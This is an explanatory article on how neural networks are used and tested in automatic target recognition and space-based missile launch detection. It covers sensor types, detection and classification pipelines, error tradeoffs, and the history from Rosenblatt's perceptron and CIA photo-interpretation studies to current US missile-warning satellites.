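# Neural networks in missile detection and automatic target recognition: how they work, how they fail and how their risks have been judged

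## From sensor signal to military decision

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and labels them by type, such as tank, truck or missile launcher. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s, often for aircraft and satellites that look down at the ground. A related field, early warning, detects and reports missile launches so that leaders can decide how to respond. In both fields, sensors deliver far more data than people can examine, and software has to find the small part that matters. Researchers have proposed neural networks for that job since the early 1960s. A neural network is a program whose many numerical settings are adjusted by training on examples, so no programmer has to specify what a tank looks like. Schachter (2020) reported in *Automatic target recognition*, a textbook for engineers who build ATR systems, that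 nearly all current systems use a neural network to classify targets.

### What the sensors record

Most of this work uses infrared data from satellites, optical satellite photographs or radar images, and a missile looks different in each.

Infrared sensors measure heat radiation. The United States watches for launches with the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which has satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and further sensors in long elliptical orbits. According to the U.S. Space Force fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System*, each geosynchronous satellite carries a scanner that sweeps the Earth continuously and a second sensor that revisits chosen areas quickly. Onboard processors pick out events and send them to the ground with the raw data. Rocket exhaust is very hot, but from some 36,000 kilometres away it fills only a pixel or a few,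 so a launch appears as a dot with no recognisable outline. The dot moves from frame to frame and disappears when the motor stops burning. The system can still identify a missile's type, speed at burnout, trajectory and likely point of impact, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. This requires measuring the dot's brightness and path over time, because a single frame does not contain enough information.

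Optical photographs show shape, and analysts often recognise a missile site before they can make out a missile. US intelligence agencies use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) to grade images from 0 to 9 by what a trained analyst can find in them. IEEE's *Image Interpretability Rating Scale* (2022) records separate versions for visible, radar, infrared and multispectral images. On the visible scale in the *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, an analyst can identify a base for the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile, from its roads and layout at level 2, and can see an open silo door at level 4. At level 5 an analyst can tell the launch vehicle of the SS-25, a Russian road-mobile intercontinental missile, from its support vans if the base is known and no camouflage covers the vehicles. An analyst needs a level 9 image to make out the screws on a missile.

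Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that the sensor collects along its path, by day or night and through cloud. Metal surfaces and corners return strong echoes, so a vehicle appears as a tight group of bright points with a dark radar shadow behind it, while grass and trees give a more even, grainy brightness. The outline that makes a tank obvious in a photograph may be missing, and the pattern of points changes with the viewing angle. SAR images can still show fine detail. A 1993 issue of the Lincoln Laboratory Journal showed that an airborne radar at the laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, had resolved the flagpole on a golf green from 7 kilometres away.

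Dan Dudgeon and Richard Lacoss, who introduced that issue, used a thermal image of a tank to show how much one target can vary. The tank may be hotter or colder than the ground behind it, its side and front have different outlines, and its turret and gun barrel move. Clutter surrounds it, meaning everything in the data that can resemble a target but is not one, such as trees, buildings and civilian trucks. Clutter makes up most of any image because targets are rare.

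### The steps inside "recognition"

"Recognition" covers several operations that can fail separately. Detection finds a spot that deserves a closer look. Tracking joins detections from successive moments into a candidate track, which may represent one moving object. Classification assigns a broad category, such as tracked vehicle, and identification assigns a specific type, such as the T-72 tank. The decision to act comes last and depends on intentions, rules and consequences, about which the sensor data contain very little information.

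Engineers do not use these words uniformly, as Dudgeon and Lacoss acknowledged. They define a detection as anything interesting enough to analyze further, which may well include a tree. Under Schachter's scoring rules, a detection counts only if the reported position matches a real target. A claim that a system "made 100 detections" therefore means little unless its author specifies the definition.

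In principle software could skip detection and search every part of an image for every type of vehicle. The computing cost would be prohibitive, so designers put a cheap test first and expensive ones after it. Leslie Novak, Gregory Owirka and Christine Netishen described a three-stage radar system of this kind in the same Lincoln Laboratory Journal issue. Its first stage compares the brightness X of each cell in the image with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a ring of 80 cells around it, and keeps the cell if

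(X − μ) / σ > K,

where K is a constant that the engineers choose. A gap between the cell and the ring keeps the vehicle's own echoes out of the average. The second stage cuts out a square of 120 feet around each surviving bright spot and rejects natural clutter by its texture. The third compares what is left with stored images of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, then either names a type or discards the object as clutter.

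Launch detection follows a different order, in which software must first build a track because a lone dot has almost nothing in it to classify. Schachter explained that tracking therefore developed separately from ATR, and that the two are merging only as sensors resolve more detail. He also noted that people still make the final decision in most current systems, which is why some engineers prefer the name *aided* target recognition.

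### How a network turns pixels into a score

An image reaches the software as a grid of numbers, one or more per pixel. The first layer of a network takes a small patch of the grid, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and, in a common design, replaces a negative total with zero. In a convolutional network, a standard kind for images, the same weights slide across the whole picture, so a set of weights that responds to a bright edge does so wherever the edge lies. Later layers repeat the operation on the outputs of earlier ones. The last layer produces a total z for each class, and a standard formula converts these totals into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

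p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training sets the weights. Engineers collect images and label each with the right answer. For every image the computer calculates a loss, −log p, where p is the score that the network gave to the correct class: a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. A method called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to find how the loss L would change with each weight w, and every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

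w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. After many passes through the examples, the engineers freeze the weights and test the network on images they held back.

This procedure includes no description of a launcher or a tank, so the weights settle on whatever pixel patterns separate the labels in the training set. Those patterns may belong to the vehicle or to the field where it was photographed. Performance on new data therefore depends on how representative the examples were, which Dudgeon and Lacoss identified in 1993 as a central difficulty for networks. This is a problem for military use because, as Schachter pointed out, images of some target types are scarce or do not exist, and the adversary is presumably trying to defeat recognition. He wanted engineers to be able to "damp down" proposals that treat an off-the-shelf deep network as a miracle cure.

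Template matching compares a new object with stored images. For each vehicle type, Novak and his co-authors kept 72 reference images taken from all round the vehicle, each an average of five radar images at neighbouring angles. Their software correlated a new object with these references, chose the type with the best match, and called the object clutter if no correlation reached 0.7. An engineer can look up which reference matched and how well. However, a vehicle under a net, or one imaged from a different height, may resemble none of the references.

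Hand-written rules put the engineers' knowledge of targets into the program. In a vehicle, a few bright points carry much of the returned energy, so the texture stage of the Lincoln Laboratory system measured the share of the total that came from the brightest 5%. Other systems of the period looked for named parts, such as a gun, turret and hull in the right arrangement. People can read and dispute rules like these. A trained network has no equivalent list to inspect, though it can pick up differences that no engineer thought to write down.

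The basic network described above also has no built-in way to indicate that an object belongs to none of its training classes, because its scores for those classes must sum to 1. Designers can add a class for clutter or a separate test to handle such objects. A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% probability only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

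### Counting the errors

Someone must set a threshold, the score above which the system reports a target. Suppose a network scores 1,000 image patches, of which 100 show missile launchers and 900 show something else. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Launchers reported | Launchers missed | False alarms | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
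| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 9 | 50% | 1% | 85% |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system reports, which is 80 of 100 at a threshold of 0.6. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets, here 45 of 900. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, here 80 of 125. Precision depends on the mix of objects as well as on the network. When real targets are very rare, as missile launches are, precision can be very low even if the detection rate is high and the false alarm rate is low.

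All three rows use the same network. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 removes 171 false alarms but misses 45 more launchers, and no setting avoids this tradeoff. A detection rate is therefore incomplete without the false alarm rate at the same threshold. When Schachter screened detection algorithms, he fixed the detection rate at 90% and measured the percentage of clutter that each algorithm let through.

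Better data can improve detection and reduce false alarms at the same time. Novak and his co-authors ran their system on 162 camouflaged vehicles and, separately, on 5 square kilometres of countryside. They counted false alarms by area, the other common way to state the rate. With radar images that combined three polarisations, the first stage found 82% of the vehicles at about 30 false alarms per square kilometre. The two later stages cut the false alarms to 0.3 per square kilometre and the detection rate to 70%. With a single polarisation and the same false alarm rate, the system found only 24%. It also found all 177 vehicles without camouflage, but the team had trained it and set its thresholds on those vehicles, so that result is no evidence of how well it would detect others.

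Detection rates also depend on the scoring rules, so two teams can report different rates for identical output. The rules specify how close a reported position must be to the true one, and Schachter noted that testers may excuse a system for missing targets that were out of range or that a human eye could not make out.

### What an error costs

Where the threshold belongs depends on the price of each mistake. If the score p is a well-calibrated probability, then reporting is the cheaper choice whenever p × (cost of a miss) exceeds (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm), which puts the best threshold at

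t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Errors are easier to tolerate when the software only cues an analyst, marking places in an image for a person to check. NATO uses ATR this way at Sigonella air base in Sicily, where software from the Danish company Terma helps operators interpret SAR data from Global Hawk drones, according to Shephard Media's *NATO AGS Terma system verified*. If a false alarm wastes one minute and a missed launcher is as bad as 99 wasted minutes, the formula gives a threshold of 0.01. Errors can still do harm, since operators who see a hundred false marks for each real one may stop looking, and a person may never look at a launcher that the software misses.

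When the output warns a government of a nuclear attack, either kind of error can do enormous harm. A false alarm could help to start a war, and a miss takes away the minutes in which leaders might respond. The formula still gives a threshold, but even the best threshold leaves an intolerable expected loss. Reducing that loss takes more information, which is the reason for dual phenomenology, the rule that a second sensor, working on a different physical principle, must confirm an attack warning.

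When a defender fires an interceptor, a missile meant to destroy an incoming one, people have little or no time to check the software's output. The software must separate the warhead from decoys and debris while the interceptor closes on them at several kilometres per second. A false alarm, in which the software mistakes a decoy for the warhead, wastes an interceptor from a limited stock and may also cause a miss by letting the real warhead through.

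When a system selects targets for attack, a false alarm endangers whoever is at the spot. At the last stage of the Lincoln Laboratory test, the system labelled 14% of the clutter as armoured personnel carriers. The published densities suggest a sample of only about fifteen objects, so the percentage deserves little weight. A weapon that chose its own targets from the same list would have fired on the mislabelled objects, whereas an analyst would have wasted a moment's attention on each.

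## The first proposals, from the perceptron to the 1990s

Engineers proposed neural networks for reading aerial photographs almost as soon as they had built one. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published the idea of the perceptron, a machine that would learn from examples to tell visual patterns apart. The US Navy funded a working model, the Mark I Perceptron. By 1961 Rosenblatt's colleague Albert Murray had tried the Mark I on simplified pictures of ships, aircraft and storage tanks. In 1963 the CIA's photo analysts were considering whether to fund the work.

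### How the Mark I learned

A lens projected each picture onto a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors, which registered light or dark and nothing in between. Wires ran from the sensors, in a partly random pattern, to a layer of association units. A unit switched on when enough of its own sensors were active. This wiring stayed fixed. Learning changed only the weights that linked the association units to a response unit, which computed

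s = T + Σ w_i · a_i

Here a_i is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, w_i is its weight, and T is a constant. A positive s stood for one class and a negative s for the other.

A teaching note of 1962 in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) explains the learning rule with a model small enough to work by hand. The model has ten association units and must separate the letter P from the letter E, each in four positions. The sum s should be positive for P and negative for E. The weights start at zero and T is 10, so the first P correctly gives s = 10, but the first E gives 10 too. The rule corrects this error by moving s about as far to the other side of zero, a change of −20. Three units are on, so each of their weights drops by 7 after rounding, and s becomes 10 − 21 = −11. The next P then gives −4, which is wrong, so the weights of its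 active units go up a little. After more rounds of correction the model classifies all eight letters correctly, though some sums are only 1 away from zero. Those eight were also the training examples, so the exercise gives no evidence about new letters.

The perceptron's correction changed only the last set of weights, so the perceptron was limited to whatever features its random wiring happened to detect. Backpropagation also adjusts the earlier layers.

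### Murray's tests on silhouettes

Murray's modest goal in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* (1961) was a machine that would search large amounts of mostly uninteresting film for one kind of object. He could not use real photographs, because the coarse grid would have turned them into an "unintelligible hodgepodge of black spots". He began with letters and simple shapes. For later tests he traced objects in aerial photographs, filled in the tracings to make solid silhouettes and projected them from slides. The aircraft silhouette showed a plane inside a revetment, a protective bank around a parking place.

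| Target | Targets reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| X, among other shapes, lines and dots | 78 of 78 | 33 of 200 |
| Ship, on a background of lines or dots | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Aircraft in a revetment | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

The machine misclassified every E and every O as an X, but only one K in ten, although a K looks much more like an X to a human reader. It was probably not identifying an X by its crossing strokes.

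Murray tried two remedies for false alarms. One was to show each pattern in four positions and combine the responses, which cut the false-alarm rate for an isolated X from 27% to 3%. The other was negative training, in which he also trained the machine on things that were not targets. Negative training reduced detections when two shapes appeared together. For a circle paired with another shape, it cut the false-alarm rate from 43% to 10%, but the detection rate fell from 91% to 50%. He suspected that several alternating rounds of training would recover most of the lost detections, but he had run only one.

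The machine's response also depended on the pattern's size and background. Murray trained it on a regular grid of dots, like a depot of storage tanks seen from above, and tested it 20 times under each condition. It responded in every test at the original size, but in 40% of tests when he shrank the pattern to 0.6 of that size. With a dense background of lines, it responded in 20% of tests at the original size.

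The samples are so small that a score of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 62% to almost 100%. The test also used the same ship as the training slides, always the same way up. More importantly, a person had already found each object in the photograph and drawn its outline. Murray listed that step, separating an object from its background, among the main unsolved problems.

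### What the CIA's analysts wanted

The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC) in Washington, directed by Arthur Lundahl of the CIA, had too few people to examine its film. In August 1960 the first successful flight of CORONA, a satellite that returned its film to Earth, covered more of the Soviet Union than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. Less than two months later, Lundahl asked for research into machines that could tell man-made features from natural ones and find specific shapes. O'Connor (2023) reconstructed this history from declassified memos in *Undercover Algorithm*.

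During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, Navy and Air Force pilots flew 168 low-level missions over known sites in Cuba in under 25 days, so analysts had to examine the same places again and again. They worked overtime to get through the photographs, and Lundahl knew that better satellites were coming.

In March 1963, as the Navy prepared to stop funding the perceptron, Lundahl asked his head of research and development, John Cain, whether NPIC should support it. Cain's staff went to two briefings and reported on 2 April. They called the perceptron research comprehensive but slow, and recommended supporting it. They were also impressed by Conflex, a more compact "conditioned reflex" computer from a younger research group, and thought such a group might be the first to produce a practical device.

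In NPIC's *Technical Development Program June 1963*, Cain wrote that trained analysts were spending their time on two sorts of photograph that were rarely worth it. "Negatively significant" images showed that nothing had changed at a site, which could be essential to know but was tedious to establish. "Highly redundant" images showed a site that other recent photographs already covered. He argued that better viewing equipment would not help much because the limit was the number of people. He wanted a system that would scan film quickly and mark the photographs likely to have intelligence value.

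This division of labour is sensible, and O'Connor argues that it still shapes what intelligence agencies want from such software. It depends heavily on a low miss rate, since nobody would look at the photographs the software rejected. Cain's plan gave no figure for how many misses would be acceptable.

Part of the job may not have needed recognition. The same plan describes a Change Detector, which lined up two photographs of the same area and displayed the differences. Engineers had already built a trial version, but it resolved only 24 line pairs per millimetre, while NPIC was expecting film with 200 lines or more.

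### Finding the object before naming it

The CIA file of April 1963 includes a design for a complete photo-reading system, which its designers were simulating on an IBM 704 computer. The perceptron had only a small part in it. Other programs first had to find each object, cut it out, centre it, turn it upright and scale it to a standard size. A perceptron-like classifier would then identify the object.

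The software found objects with much the same brightness test as the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory radar system, with a square frame of points instead of the ring and a cut-off of two standard deviations. The results depended heavily on the size of the frame. In one photograph, a frame 8 points wide broke buildings into pieces and one 32 points wide ran them together, yet only the largest frame picked up a seaplane ramp. Scaling caused another problem, because a small cluster of stray points looked like a building once it was enlarged to the standard size. The designers planned to pass the original size to the classifier so it could reject these clusters. They called detection the hardest part of the problem "by far".

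The classifier itself did very well on clean input. In results dated December 1962, it correctly classified 444 of 450 silhouettes (98.7%), including all 240 aircraft of four types. The other classes were ships, buildings and tanks, probably storage tanks. It also misclassified 8 of 270 other shapes as targets, a false alarm rate of 3%. On film with a thousand irrelevant objects for every real target, that rate would mean about 30 false alarms for each correct detection.

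All of these silhouettes were synthetic. The design paper in the same file warned that there were too few data on such patterns to support a firm statement about performance. The tests are even weaker evidence of performance on a photograph in which a shadow joins an aircraft to a hangar.

The perceptron never led to an operational system at NPIC. In January 1966 the centre issued a new contract for automatic target recognition that did not include the perceptron. The contract's justification listed four other prototypes, from the Army, the Air Force and Stanford, and described serious deficiencies in all of them. The Mark I perceptron went to the Smithsonian Institution in 1967.

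Historians explain the episode differently. O'Connor, who spent most of a 31-year government career in imagery analysis, describes managers trying to cope with too much film. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, describes an effort to shorten the time between recognising a target and acting on it, driven by fear of weapons that the United States could not see. Cain's plan supports O'Connor on the motive, since its argument is about manpower. Irwin also argues that institutions decided in advance what counted as a target. The 1962 test fits that description, because someone had to choose the list of aircraft before the machine could learn it.

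### Hidden layers and a sonar test

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could not do. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the answer should be yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the machine answers yes only when a single weighted sum, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is positive. With one input on, both b + w₁ and b + w₂ must be positive, so their total, 2b + w₁ + w₂, is positive. With neither input on, b must be zero or negative, and with both on, b + w₁ + w₂ must be zero or negative. These two also add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, which therefore cannot be positive, so no choice of weights works.

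A layer of units between input and output removes the problem, if researchers can train it. The Mark I had such a layer but could not adjust it. The book helped to dry up funding for years, though it appeared too late to have influenced NPIC's 1966 decision. Interest revived in the 1980s, when backpropagation gave researchers a practical way to train these "hidden" layers.

In *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets* (1988), Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski tested whether a hidden layer helped networks distinguish sonar echoes off a metal cylinder on the seabed from echoes off a rock. Each echo was represented by 60 numbers that described its energy at different frequencies. They trained the networks on 104 echoes and tested them on another 104. The best network classified 90.4% of the test echoes correctly, compared with 73.1% for a network with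 no hidden layer.

That gap, about 94 correct answers against 76, is the most useful result. It is good evidence that the hidden layer captured a real pattern in these echoes that a single weighted sum could not. The 90.4% figure is less certain. Even if the test echoes were independent, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 83% to 95%. They were not, because many of them came from the same object. The figure is also the best result from networks of several sizes, which biases it slightly upward. A different rock, cylinder or stretch of seabed could produce a quite different score.

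The test also did not measure whether the network could detect an object, because every echo came from one of the two objects. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) went well beyond the experiment when it introduced the network as one that "remotely detects undersea mines".

### The evidence DARPA's panels asked for

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned that study because it could not tell how much of the new excitement about neural networks was justified. A 1987 conference on them had drawn about 2,000 people. From October 1987 to February 1988, panels of researchers heard some 250 presentations and looked for possible uses in defence systems. They kept returning to three questions from the physicist Richard Feynman: what neural networks are good for, how anyone knows that, and how well other methods do the same job.

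The applications panel reviewed 77 projects. Vision was the largest group, with 31 entries. The projects it examined closely included target recognition, target tracking and the sonar classifier. Only four of the 77 had led to systems in use, none of them military. These assessed loan applicants, monitored a light-bulb production line, recognised a vocabulary of 100 words and stabilised signals on telephone lines.

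One of the defence projects tackled a problem that Murray had avoided. It used laser radar images in which two trees hid parts of a tank. A network with 400,000 units and 17 million connections filled in the missing boundaries, though it ran slowly on an ordinary computer of the time. The network only separated the tank from its surroundings, producing a cleaner outline for another program to classify.

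Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who sponsored the study, expected neural networks to be the next major advance in computing, but the study's applications panel was much more skeptical. It complained that researchers could easily define a "toy" problem on which a network would look excellent, while real data had quirks that artificial data left out. It advised readers to give little weight to results from networks with vastly more weights than training examples. It also proposed standard databases, so that different designs could be tested on the same data. An often-told story about a network that learned the weather instead of the tanks also illustrates how good results on poorly chosen data can mislead.

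By this standard the sonar result looks respectable but thinly supported. Gorman and Sejnowski used real sonar data and kept half of it for testing. However, the network illustrated in their study has 60 inputs, 12 hidden units and 2 outputs, which makes 60 × 12 + 12 × 2 = 744 connection weights, or about seven for every training echo.

The panel also explained why adding examples would not fix a poor design. Suppose an engineer connects every point of a 100 by 100 image to every unit of the first layer and tries to train the network to recognise a shape wherever it lies. Such a network has no built-in information about which points are neighbours. Moving a shape reorders the 10,000 inputs in one particular way. If shapes that leave one edge come back at the opposite edge, 10,000 reorderings correspond to moves. The number of possible reorderings is 10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998 and so on down to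 1, which has more than 35,000 digits. The examples would have to distinguish the moves from all the other reorderings, and the panel thought that this could take longer than the life of the universe.

Its preferred alternative was the neocognitron, a network by the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima. Like convolutional networks, the neocognitron applies the same weights at every position.

### Data, computing and design

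In *Survey of Neural Network Technology for Automatic Target Recognition* (1990), Michael Roth was hopeful that new learning methods and dedicated hardware could provide important tools for the field. Steven Rogers and colleagues were more cautious in *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* (1995). They wrote that no general-purpose system existed, and that demonstrations on military data were only proof of principle until someone had fielded the systems and tried them in combat. They also observed that most neural network research in the field had gone into classification and little into the stages before it, an imbalance that the CIA file also shows in 1963.

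Some of the obstacles in these works were plainly computing problems. The Mark I had 400 sensors and could not register shades of grey. O'Connor puts the speed of the IBM 704 at about 4,000 operations a second and also blames a lack of storage. In 1988 available machines could simulate roughly 10 million connections a second, while MIT Lincoln Laboratory put the nervous system of a fly at a billion. Nobody knew how long it would take to train a network large enough for real images.

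Faster computers would not have solved the data problems. Rosenblatt had a handful of images, the 1962 classifier was trained on synthetic silhouettes, and the sonar network's data came from only two objects. Without shared test sets, nobody could tell whether one design was better than another.

Finding an object in clutter and recognising it at any position, size or angle were design problems. The neocognitron offered a way to handle changes in position, but changes in size and angle remained difficult, as did objects that blended into their surroundings.

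Computing power has since grown enormously, but the supply of data has grown less evenly. Researchers working on everyday photographs got ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million images, but Schachter found in 2020 that images of some military targets were still scarce.

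## Detecting a missile launch from space

Real missile launches are even scarcer than images of military vehicles. US Space Force operators track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). That implies five or six real events a month, though the figures are round numbers from a press release, and a war can quickly raise the number of real events. The scarcity of real launches limits how much engineers can train a network on them, and the large number of false alarms makes any single alarm weak evidence.

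### From hot exhaust to an operator's screen

A rocket's exhaust contains hot carbon dioxide and water vapour, which radiate strongly at certain infrared wavelengths. The same gases in the lower atmosphere are much cooler and absorb those wavelengths. A satellite sensor tuned to these wavelengths receives little radiation from the ground, so the Earth looks dark and a missile stands out once it has climbed above the thickest air. Below that height, air and cloud may hide it.

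Software then removes what is left of the background. One simple method keeps a running estimate B of each pixel's normal brightness. When a new frame gives a brightness I, the software calculates the difference I − B and then updates the estimate:

B ← (1 − α)·B + α·I

With a small α, such as 0.05, the estimate changes slowly, so subtracting it removes a warm desert but leaves the sudden flare of a rocket motor. The method assumes that each pixel always covers the same place. If the satellite's aim drifts by a fraction of a pixel, a pixel at the edge of a bright cloud can brighten even though nothing on Earth has changed.

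The threshold step keeps a pixel if the difference is more than K times the usual noise. If a frame has a million pixels and the noise follows a bell curve, noise alone produces about 32 detections per frame at K = 4 and roughly one every three or four frames at K = 5, but the higher setting misses more dim missiles. Real clutter produces many more extreme values than a bell curve does, so actual false detection rates are higher than these figures.

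A tracker uses a dot's position and speed to predict where the dot should appear next, and it extends the candidate track if it finds a detection near that point. Random noise seldom produces a long track this way, though glint from a cloud edge can.

Classification compares the track's brightness, burn time, speed and altitude with profiles of known missiles. If the match is close enough, an operator checks the track and passes on a report. People may still do parts of this work better than the software. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, a US military publicity article, credits one operator with beating an automated task every time and so improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. This is weak evidence because the article does not identify the task or give the number of trials.

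A neural network could enter this chain at several points.

| Step | Classical method | Possible job for a network |
|---|---|---|
| Background removal | Subtract a running average of earlier frames | Predict the background from neighbouring pixels and earlier frames |
| Threshold | Keep pixels that exceed the noise by a fixed multiple | Score each small patch of the image |
| Candidate track | Predict the next position and look for a detection there | Score a whole sequence of frames |
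| Classification | Compare the track with stored profiles | Score the track from the same measurements |

A network at the threshold step could find dim missiles that a fixed cut-off would discard, but its mistakes would carry through to every later step. A network placed after the tracker is safer to introduce, because engineers can switch it off without changing the rest of the system. However, it can only sort the tracks it receives, so it cannot recover a missile that an earlier step has lost.

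### What imitates a launch

Sunlight causes some of the most troublesome false alarms. Cloud tops and water reflect it towards the satellite at certain angles, and the bright spot moves as the angles change. In 1983, sunlit clouds set off a Soviet launch warning. Forest fires and volcanic eruptions are also hot enough to register. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Defense Support Program satellites, which the United States used for missile warning from 1970, detected both. Burning fuel, flares, exploding ordnance and factories can also look like missiles to a sensor on an aircraft.

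A warning system can rule out many of these by their motion and duration. A forest fire burns for days in one place, while a large missile accelerates for a few minutes and then its motor stops. But when a fire has just flared up or appeared through a gap in the clouds, the system has little history to examine and cannot wait days for more.

A faster test is to compare a source's brightness in two neighbouring infrared bands. Hot exhaust gas is especially bright near 4.3 micrometres, where carbon dioxide radiates, while reflected sunlight spreads across a much wider range of wavelengths. Exhaust is therefore brighter in the carbon dioxide band, and sun glint is brighter in the other. The test is less useful for ruling out fires, since flames also contain hot carbon dioxide.

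### Published designs and their tests

Much of the open research on neural networks for missile detection concerns aircraft self-protection. A sensor on the aircraft looks for an approaching missile, perhaps from a few kilometres away, and the aircraft has seconds to release flares or jam the missile's seeker. Taylor (2026), in *Improved threat detection system to be developed for U.S. Army*, described a current example, a helicopter sensor from the defence company Northrop Grumman that should also detect drones and small-arms fire. A missile fills very little of a satellite's image too, but the distance, background and consequences of an error are different, so error rates from an aircraft sensor do not carry over to a satellite.

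The most detailed of these designs is in *A Radial Basis Function Neural Network Approach to Two-Color Infrared Missile Detection* (Chan, 2001), a thesis by an Australian air force officer at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. It too concerns aircraft self-protection. The sensor recorded 256-by-256-pixel images, alternating between the carbon dioxide band and a neighbouring one.

Chan's software compared each pixel with its eight neighbours and calculated two numbers per band. The first was the pixel's brightness divided by the average of its neighbours. The second was (X − μ)/σ, where X is the pixel's brightness and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its neighbours. The 1993 Lincoln Laboratory radar system used the same (X − μ)/σ contrast test in its first stage. Chan would have preferred to give the network all 18 brightness values, but his computer had 128 megabytes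 of memory and could not complete the training.

A radial basis function network compares an input with a set of reference points. In simplified form, its score for an input x is

s(x) = Σ w_j · exp(−‖x − c_j‖² / r_j²)

where ‖x − c_j‖ is the distance between the input and reference point c_j, r_j is a radius that sets how far the point's influence reaches, and w_j is its weight. An input close to reference points with large positive weights gets a high score. Chan's network had 103 reference points. He trained it on 2,000 patches that contained a missile and 10,000 patches of beach and countryside, with target scores of 1 and 0.

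Chan claims in his thesis that the method detected all the missiles in data not used for training. But when he ran the network over a whole test frame, 401 pixels scored 95% or more, and only one held the missile. Keeping only the pixels that scored that high again in the next pair of images cut the number to 99. He then tried applying a brightness cut-off before the network, which left 26 pixels. The missile's pixel scored close to 100%, and none of the others scored above 40%.

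That last result depends on favourable conditions. Chan chose the cut-off after looking at the brightness of the same test image. The missile was firing in place on a featureless test range and was the brightest object in the scene, so brightness alone was nearly enough to pick it out. In a scene with a brighter fire, the same cut-off would have let the fire through to the network. Chan had also left a bright patch of apparent lens glare out of one training image, which removed an example of what causes false alarms. He acknowledged that a missile that stays in one place is no threat to an aircraft, and that a practical system would need data from missiles in flight.

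The best threshold also changed during the firing. While the motor burned at full power, the network detected the missile at any threshold up to 0.85, and thresholds of 0.6 or more gave no false alarms. After the motor cut out, any threshold above 0.45 missed the missile, so a threshold fixed at 0.6 would have stopped detecting it.

*Neural network approaches for multi-spectral missile discrimination* (Altinigneli and Gadaleta, 2008) describes two designs that use changes over time to identify missiles, for warning systems that trigger countermeasures. In the first, engineers calculate how an object's measurements change from frame to frame and give the results to an ordinary network. In the second, the network receives each frame's measurements in turn, and a "context layer" carries information forward from earlier frames. This network has to learn from examples which changes matter, so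 it needs enough realistic sequences. The tests combined simulated missiles with recorded backgrounds. The abstract gives no error rates, so it does not show which design was better.

Recent researchers mostly detect small infrared targets with convolutional networks that mark target pixels in single images, and they often report false alarms per pixel. Even a rate of one false alarm per million pixels would produce about 86,400 false detections a day at one million-pixel frame per second. A tracker would remove many of them, but tests on single images cannot measure how many because the images contain no motion.

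### Why launches are hard to learn from

Five or six real events a month would give about 65 a year, spread over many types of missile, seasons and viewing angles. Most peacetime launches also come from a small number of test ranges. A network trained on these launches could learn to recognize the test range instead of the missile, for instance by rating a hot spot near a familiar launch site as more likely to be a missile. It would then do well on past launches but could fail on a launch from a submarine or a forest road.

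Engineers have no recorded examples of the launches that matter most, those in a large nuclear attack. If a country fired hundreds of missiles at once, they would produce overlapping tracks unlike anything in the peacetime record.

New sensors worsen the shortage of examples, because an old archive only partly matches what a new satellite records from a different orbit and in different wavelengths. Even collecting a first example can take time. The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon agency building a network of satellites in low orbit, had its first tracking satellites working by April 2024, but they had not yet been in the right place during a launch (Albon, 2024, *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*).

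Simulation can fill gaps with as many launches as engineers want, including launches of missiles that nobody has observed. Its usual weakness is that it leaves out conditions its designers did not think of. An enemy may change the fuel or motor in its missiles. Thin cloud may dim the exhaust for part of the flight, and the exhaust may light up the cloud around it. Real sensors also have faulty pixels, stray reflections and small movements that an idealized model omits.

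Altinigneli and Gadaleta pasted simulated missiles onto recorded backgrounds, which keeps the real clutter. But every missile example then contains simulated pixels and no background example does, so a network could separate the two classes by the smoothness of those pixels. A test made with the same simulator would not expose the mistake, because its missile examples would have the same smoothness.

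### What the United States is known to use

The United States has retired its oldest missile-warning satellites, those of the Defense Support Program. The first was launched in 1970, and 23 eventually reached orbit. On 1 October 2026 the Space Force announced that it had moved the last two to a disposal orbit after an exercise in early September. The current system, SBIRS, remains in service while its replacements arrive. These include three geosynchronous and two polar satellites, according to ExecutiveBiz. They also include about 30 satellites in medium orbits, the first nine of which should launch in early 2027, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

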